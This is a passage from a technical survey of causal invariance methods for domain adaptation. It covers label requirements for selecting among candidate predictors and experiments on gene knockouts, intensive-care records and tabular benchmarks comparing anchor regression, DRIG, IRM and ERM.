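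In the example, suppose we have narrowed the choice to the first two rows of the table. At t = 3, the gap between them is 0.83, so a few labels are enough. At t = 1, the gap is 0.056, which requires on the order of 18 labels. At t = 1.2, the two risks are almost equal, with a gap of 0.007, and the number rises to about 150. (The theory leaves a constant factor open, so these numbers are useful mainly for comparison.)

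The paper proves that no method can do much better when there are two candidates. With fewer than about 1/gap labels, every method that picks one of the two has, in some cases, a fixed chance of picking the one with the higher risk. A method that uses the labels in any other way has a fixed chance of an excess risk of at least an eighth of the gap. The upper and lower bounds therefore match for two candidates. For longer lists, the paper leaves open whether the factor log(K) is necessary.

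Large shifts make causal knowledge more useful because they widen the gaps in risk between invariant and non-invariant candidates. In linear models like the one in the example, the risk of the non-invariant candidates grows with t², except at coincidental parameter values, so the number of labels needed to reject them shrinks like 1/t². But the gap between two invariant sets does not grow with the shift. Between the second and third rows of the table, for example, it is always 0.5. A causal graph can help here by ruling out the weaker set in advance.

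When the gap is too small to detect, we can't reliably find an excellent candidate, so having one on the list doesn't help. In the example this does little harm, since choosing the wrong row at t = 1.2 makes the result only 0.007 worse.

The theorem also requires at least on the order of d·log(d) labels, whatever the gaps are, but this minimum doesn't grow with the accuracy we want. With d = 20 covariates, a regression on the labelled patients alone needs on the order of 2,000 labels to reach an excess risk of 0.01. If a candidate achieves that risk and the gaps are large, the procedure needs on the order of 60.

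The candidates stop being useful once the new hospital has many labels. The best invariant set in the example has an excess risk of 1/6, whereas a regression on all four covariates, fitted to n labels from the new hospital, has an error of order 4/n, which falls below 1/6 at about 24 labels.

The paper's simulations of this example used four or eight labels. At small shifts, the procedure chose all four covariates, and at large shifts it switched to the best invariant set. At medium shifts, four labels were too few to reject the bad candidates, and the procedure's risk rose above that of the best invariant set. This increase was larger when there were more candidates, and using eight labels reduced it considerably.

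### Experiments on real data

The first experiment used a light tunnel, a physical device with a known causal structure that contains a lamp, polarising filters and light sensors. The task was to predict one sensor's reading from other measurements. Three training environments supplied 10,000 observations each, and an intervention that caused a strong shift produced the new environment. The predictor fitted to the pooled training data had the largest error, followed by anchor regression and then by a predictor using the covariates that invariant causal prediction reported. The new procedure had a low error with few labels and did better than simple selection with more labels.

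A second experiment predicted the lamp's brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel. Applying ERM, IRM and group distributionally robust optimisation to every combination of three training environments gave 21 candidate predictors, all linear in features from CLIP, a pretrained image model. When trained on all three environments, the methods gave very similar predictors with large errors. Given labels from the new environment, only the new procedure did about as well as whichever was better, the best candidate or a predictor trained on those labels alone. Simple selection among the candidates sometimes did worse than training on those labels alone.

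The third experiment used ten genes, one of which was the outcome. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of covariates, probably because unmeasured genes caused confounding, so all 512 subsets of the other nine genes became candidates. The experiment therefore tests the selection procedure but not the value of causal knowledge, because the candidate list contains no such knowledge. The list also offers little protection in theory, since log(512) is about 6, close to the nine covariates of an ordinary regression.

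All three experiments replaced the theorem's constants with estimates from the labelled data. The paper found that this worked best in practice, but the guarantee may not hold for these versions of the procedure.

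## Tests on gene knockouts, hospital records and tabular data

These methods are harder to test on real data than in simulations, because nobody knows the true causal coefficients, and often nobody knows what changed between environments. Gene knockout experiments avoid the second problem, since the experimenters choose which gene to knock out.

### Training on one knockout and testing on others

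In 2022, Replogle and colleagues published measurements of gene activity in single cells. In some of the cells, they had used CRISPR interference to suppress one chosen gene. The cells with a given gene suppressed form one environment, and the untreated cells form the reference environment.

Kostin and colleagues used 162,751 of these cells, with measurements of 622 genes. They kept the 28 genes that were always active in untreated cells and predicted each one's activity from three covariates, the genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data were 10,691 untreated cells and 20 cells from a knockout of one covariate. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from knockouts of the other two covariates, and the rest came from the same knockout as in training. Three choices of training knockout and four test mixtures gave 12 comparisons per gene, or 336 in total.

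In hospital terms, the methods learned from the reference hospital and one that had changed its doses. They then predicted heart rates for a group of patients, some from hospitals that had changed something else.

When all the test cells came from the training knockout, anchor regression and DRIG predicted best. When the test set included cells from new knockouts, both did worse than OLS. The worst-case robust predictor did better than these methods, and its lead grew with the share of cells from new knockouts. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the older invariance methods rose considerably. Each point on Kostin and colleagues' curves is an average over 84 combinations of outcome gene and training knockout, so individual genes may behave differently.

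The theory of unseen directions predicts that anchor regression and DRIG lose their advantage here. They may have fallen behind OLS for the same reason as in the earlier example with correlated covariates, since genes strongly correlated with the same outcome are probably also correlated with one another.

For the worst-case robust predictor in this test, Kostin and colleagues set the shift strength to 50 and C_ker, the bound on the unseen part of the causal parameter, to 1. With these values, the best predictor in the running example would ignore temperature, so the gene predictor probably gave almost no weight to the directions that its training knockout hadn't moved. Under large shifts in the running example, ignoring temperature beats OLS only if temperature's true effect is less than half its OLS weight. So if the linear model is roughly right for these genes, the result suggests that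 much of their correlation with the outcome wasn't causal.

Anchor regression and DRIG also used γ = 50, but in these methods γ multiplies the average training shift. If this average weights environments by their number of cells, the 20 perturbed cells contribute only 0.2% of the weight. In that case, γ = 50 protects against shifts about 0.3 times as large as the training knockout. The two methods may therefore have had less protection in this comparison than a reader would expect from γ = 50.

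The measure of shift strength is also rough, because a weak shift in this experiment is not the same as a small intervention. Kostin and colleagues ranked the perturbed cells by how close the suppressed gene's activity was to its average in untreated cells, then tested on the closest 10%, 20%, and so on up to 90%. In the hospital that adds two units to every dose, the same selection would pick patients with doses near the reference average, who have a severity of about −2. This would change the distribution of the hidden severity, which a small change in dosing would not do.

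### Training on knockouts of every observed gene

Shen and colleagues also tested DRIG on data on another cell type from the same publication and got a more favourable result. They chose the ten most active genes and used one as the outcome and the other nine as covariates. The training data were 11,485 untreated cells and ten knockout environments, one for each gene, with 100 to 500 cells each. For testing, they used knockouts of genes outside this group, and from the hundreds available they picked the 50 where OLS fitted to untreated cells had the largest errors.

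DRIG's largest error over these 50 environments and the other quantiles of its error fell as γ increased, but changed little above γ = 5. Anchor regression also improved with γ, but its worst errors were generally larger than DRIG's. Shen and colleagues attribute this difference to knockouts changing the variances of gene activity as well as the averages. Group distributionally robust optimisation did worse than both. DRIG also had the lowest error in most individual environments, especially when γ was large.

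DRIG therefore beat OLS on new knockouts in this test but lost to it in the test by Kostin and colleagues. The training data can explain the difference. Shen and colleagues trained on knockouts of all ten observed genes, so in a linear model a new knockout can move those genes only in directions that the training data already contained. Kostin and colleagues trained on a knockout of only one of the three covariates, so a new knockout could shift the data in an unseen direction.

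As in the test of the adaptive methods, choosing the 50 environments where OLS did worst favoured DRIG, so the result doesn't show how often DRIG helps.

Knockout data come closer than most real data to the theory's conditions. Experimenters who suppress a covariate don't directly change the outcome gene, and we know which covariate they disturbed. But suppressing a gene can also reduce its natural variation, whereas the linear model assumes that a shift only adds an independent amount. Unmeasured genes can also cause problems, as they probably did in the gene experiment in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*.

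### Intensive-care records

In hospital records, we usually don't know which directions have shifted. Shen and colleagues predicted patients' average heart rates between 48 and 72 hours after admission from 31 covariates. They trained on 784 patients from four regions of the United States and tested on 67 patients from a Boston hospital. DRIG had a lower error than OLS on the pooled data, even though none of the four regions could serve as the reference environment that DRIG's theory requires. Anchor regression and group distributionally robust optimisation did not improve on OLS. We can't tell from 67 patients in one new hospital whether DRIG's advantage would hold elsewhere.

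Londschien and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (revised February 2026), using data on about 400,000 patients in nine databases from the United States, Europe and China. They predicted two continuous outcomes (blood creatinine in 24 hours and blood lactate in 4 hours) and two events (acute kidney injury within 48 hours and circulatory failure within 8 hours).

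They tested on each of six core databases after training on the other five. The three remaining databases differ more from the rest. One comes from a Chinese children's hospital (PICdb), one contains only patients with a suspected infection (Zigong), and one covers 12 hospitals around Chicago with sparser records (NWICU). The researchers trained on all six core databases before testing on these three.

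The researchers used both linear anchor regression and anchor boosting, with the database as the anchor. They don't have a robustness guarantee for anchor boosting at finite γ, but they note that its decision trees don't make extreme predictions for unusual patients.

The table shows the main improvements over the same model without the penalty.

| Prediction task and method | Database | Improvement |
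|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, anchor boosting | PICdb | about 3% lower squared error |
| Creatinine, anchor boosting | eICU, HiRID, MIMIC-III, NWICU | about 1% lower squared error |
| Creatinine, linear anchor regression | SICdb, Zigong, PICdb | about 1% to 3% lower squared error |
| Kidney injury, anchor boosting | PICdb | about 4% better detection |
| Kidney injury, anchor boosting | some of the others | about 1% better detection |

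Detection performance here is the area under the precision–recall curve, a common measure for rare events. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty also tended to help on some databases, often the three unusual ones.

These percentages are small, so Londschien and colleagues also asked how many local patients a hospital would need to train an equally accurate model of its own. The penalty roughly doubled this number in the best cases, which were anchor boosting on MIMIC-III and linear anchor regression on eICU, SICdb and Zigong. For the children's hospital, fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the external model, and the penalty changed this number relatively little.

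Which hospitals benefit most therefore depends on the measure. The children's hospital gains the most in percentage terms, but its gain measured in local patients is smaller than those of MIMIC-III and eICU, two of the core databases. Londschien and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps most in the most dissimilar hospitals, which fits the percentages better than the numbers of patients.

Choosing the right γ in advance is also hard. The researchers left out one core database at a time and chose the γ with the best average result. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which they consider reasonable for the core databases but too small for the three unusual ones. In the linear models, the best γ also depended on how strongly the analyst shrank the coefficients towards zero, and was about ten times smaller with ten times as much shrinkage. An analyst therefore can't choose γ from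 the expected size of the shifts alone, even though the theory interprets γ as their relative size.

### When a hospital should use its own data

When a hospital has outcomes for very few of its own patients, the study finds that the external model does best unchanged. With more local patients, it recommends refitting the model. For a linear model, this means estimating new coefficients but pulling them towards the external ones, and for boosted trees it means keeping the structure of the trees and updating their predictions. Once there are enough local patients, the study recommends ignoring the external data.

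For five of the six core databases, the external data helped as much as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients would have, and they stopped helping once a hospital had about 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For creatinine and lactate at the children's hospital, they helped only as much as about 100 local patients. These figures cover the benefit of all the external data, not of the anchor penalty alone. In 2025, Burger and colleagues found similar values with a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that relies on more data and capacity instead of a penalty. They estimated that quadrupling the external data helps about as much as doubling the local data.

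It is less clear that the penalty works for the reason given in the theory. The researchers also tried diagnosis codes as anchors. Staff usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the codes can depend on the patient's illness and treatment, which violates the assumption that nothing else in the system affects an anchor. The penalty could still reduce the error, which Londschien and colleagues see as evidence that anchor regression tolerates some violations of its assumptions. But part of the benefit may come from something other than protection against the shifts the model describes, such as a general reduction in overfitting to particular groups of patients.

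The databases also differ in ways that the linear model doesn't cover. The share of records followed by circulatory failure ranges from 1.2% to 17.8%. The children's hospital and the Zigong hospital rarely recorded blood pressure, so the researchers had to change the definition of a patient without circulatory failure there. Error also varied between databases by much more than the penalty reduced it, which suggests that some outcomes are noisier in some hospitals. A large error in a new hospital therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its covariates have shifted a lot.

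### DomainBed and the strength of ERM

Successes like these are rare in large studies. In 2021, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both co-written the IRM paper, published *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced DomainBed, a set of image benchmarks for testing predictors in environments absent from training. When they tuned every method carefully and under the same conditions, ERM, the simplest method, did about as well as those designed for new environments. To count as an improvement, a new method now had to beat well-tuned ERM.

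Londschien and colleagues point out that robust methods had succeeded mainly on simulated, partly artificial or specially selected datasets, such as coloured digits. They cite a 2024 study by Rockenschaub and colleagues in which methods designed for new environments brought little benefit in intensive care. In June 2026, *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* still describes causal methods as often less accurate than ERM on realistic benchmarks.

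A weak result for IRM on images might only mean that IRM failed to find the causal features. Nastl and Hardt (2024) therefore chose the causal covariates themselves instead of relying on an algorithm to find them. They collected 16 prediction tasks with tabular data, in areas such as health, employment and social benefits. For example, a model might learn to predict which households receive food stamps in some states and then make predictions for another state.

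Nastl and Hardt trained standard models on the three nested groups of covariates that Reddy and colleagues later reused. The smallest group contained only clear causes, which Nastl and Hardt chose conservatively, and the largest also included effects of the outcome and covariates with no causal role. Models with all the covariates did best in both the training environments and new ones. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy in new environments as the others did. This is more surprising than their lower accuracy, because stability is the main reason to prefer causal predictors.

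### What the tabular comparison tests

The running example shows how this can happen without contradicting the theory. The causal predictor has constant risk because its coefficients are (1, 1), but a standard model trained on the same two causes learns the OLS coefficients, (1.5, 1.5). Restricting a model to causal covariates therefore doesn't protect it against shifts when there are hidden confounders.

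A conservative choice of causes can make a model both less accurate and less stable. Suppose the analyst is sure about the dose but leaves out temperature. In the reference hospital, a model trained on dose alone has a risk of 2.75, compared with 0.5 for a model trained on both. If temperatures then shift with second moment 1, the first model's risk rises by 1 and the second's by only 0.25. The dose-only model is less stable because the missing cause acts as a changing source of error.

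This may explain part of the result on tabular data. When Reddy and colleagues used the same groups of covariates, adding the arguable causes accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. However, Nastl and Hardt report that their findings still hold when they allow for mistakes in classifying the covariates. Their study is strong evidence against the common practical advice to select the likely causes and train an ordinary model on them. It is much weaker evidence about methods that remove confounding or limit the effect of particular shifts.

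Later work offers several explanations. Reddy and colleagues blame shifts in hidden confounders, and Zuo and Wang point to covariates that serve as proxies for unobserved causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* gives two broader reasons. The training environments usually don't determine which set of covariates is invariant, and even if they did, that set might predict poorly in a particular new environment. These explanations are compatible, and we can't determine from the accuracy results alone how much each contributes.

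Reddy and colleagues discuss a method by Eastwood and colleagues for using unstable covariates safely. It uses unlabelled data from the new environment to adjust how a model relies on these covariates, and it requires the stable and unstable covariates to be independent given the outcome. On a medical dataset not built for this problem, ERM remained competitive with the method.

### Can the benchmarks reveal a benefit?

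Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many popular benchmarks can't show the benefit of robustness. On most of them, models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the new ones. They prove that if a shift penalised models for relying on unstable relationships, this correlation shouldn't be strong.

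The next table shows the risks of three predictors for the running example, in the reference hospital and in three new ones. All three give temperature a coefficient of 1.5, but they differ in how much they rely on the dose's association with severity.

| Dose coefficient | Reference hospital | Dose shift, second moment 0.25 | Dose shift, second moment 4 | Patients two units sicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
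| 1.5 (OLS) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 (causal) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 |

Only the large dose shift reverses the ranking from the reference hospital. With the small one, OLS still does best, although its risk has started to rise. With sicker patients, OLS does best by a wide margin. A benchmark of hospitals like these two would correctly show that OLS predicts best there, but it wouldn't test what happens when a hospital changes its dosing rule substantially. Kostin and colleagues likewise explain that ERM can do better than causal methods when test shifts are limited in size or act on the outcome or hidden variables.

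The benchmark results are still relevant despite this criticism. If most new hospitals differ from the training hospitals only slightly, or mainly in how sick their patients are, ERM is the right choice for most of them. Researchers who kept only the benchmarks where ERM fails would overstate the value of robust methods, just as the selection of 50 difficult knockouts favours DRIG. Part of the dispute is over whether a benchmark should estimate average accuracy, which requires a representative sample of environments, or test robustness, which requires some large shifts of a known kind, even if they are rare.

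The knockout experiments provide such shifts, and by varying the share of new knockouts, Kostin and colleagues could see where the ranking of methods changes. This would be harder with hospital records. We could use the covariates to sort new hospitals by the size and direction of their shifts, but to tell whether a shift came from changed dosing rules or sicker patients, we would need further information, such as a record of which treatment policies had changed.
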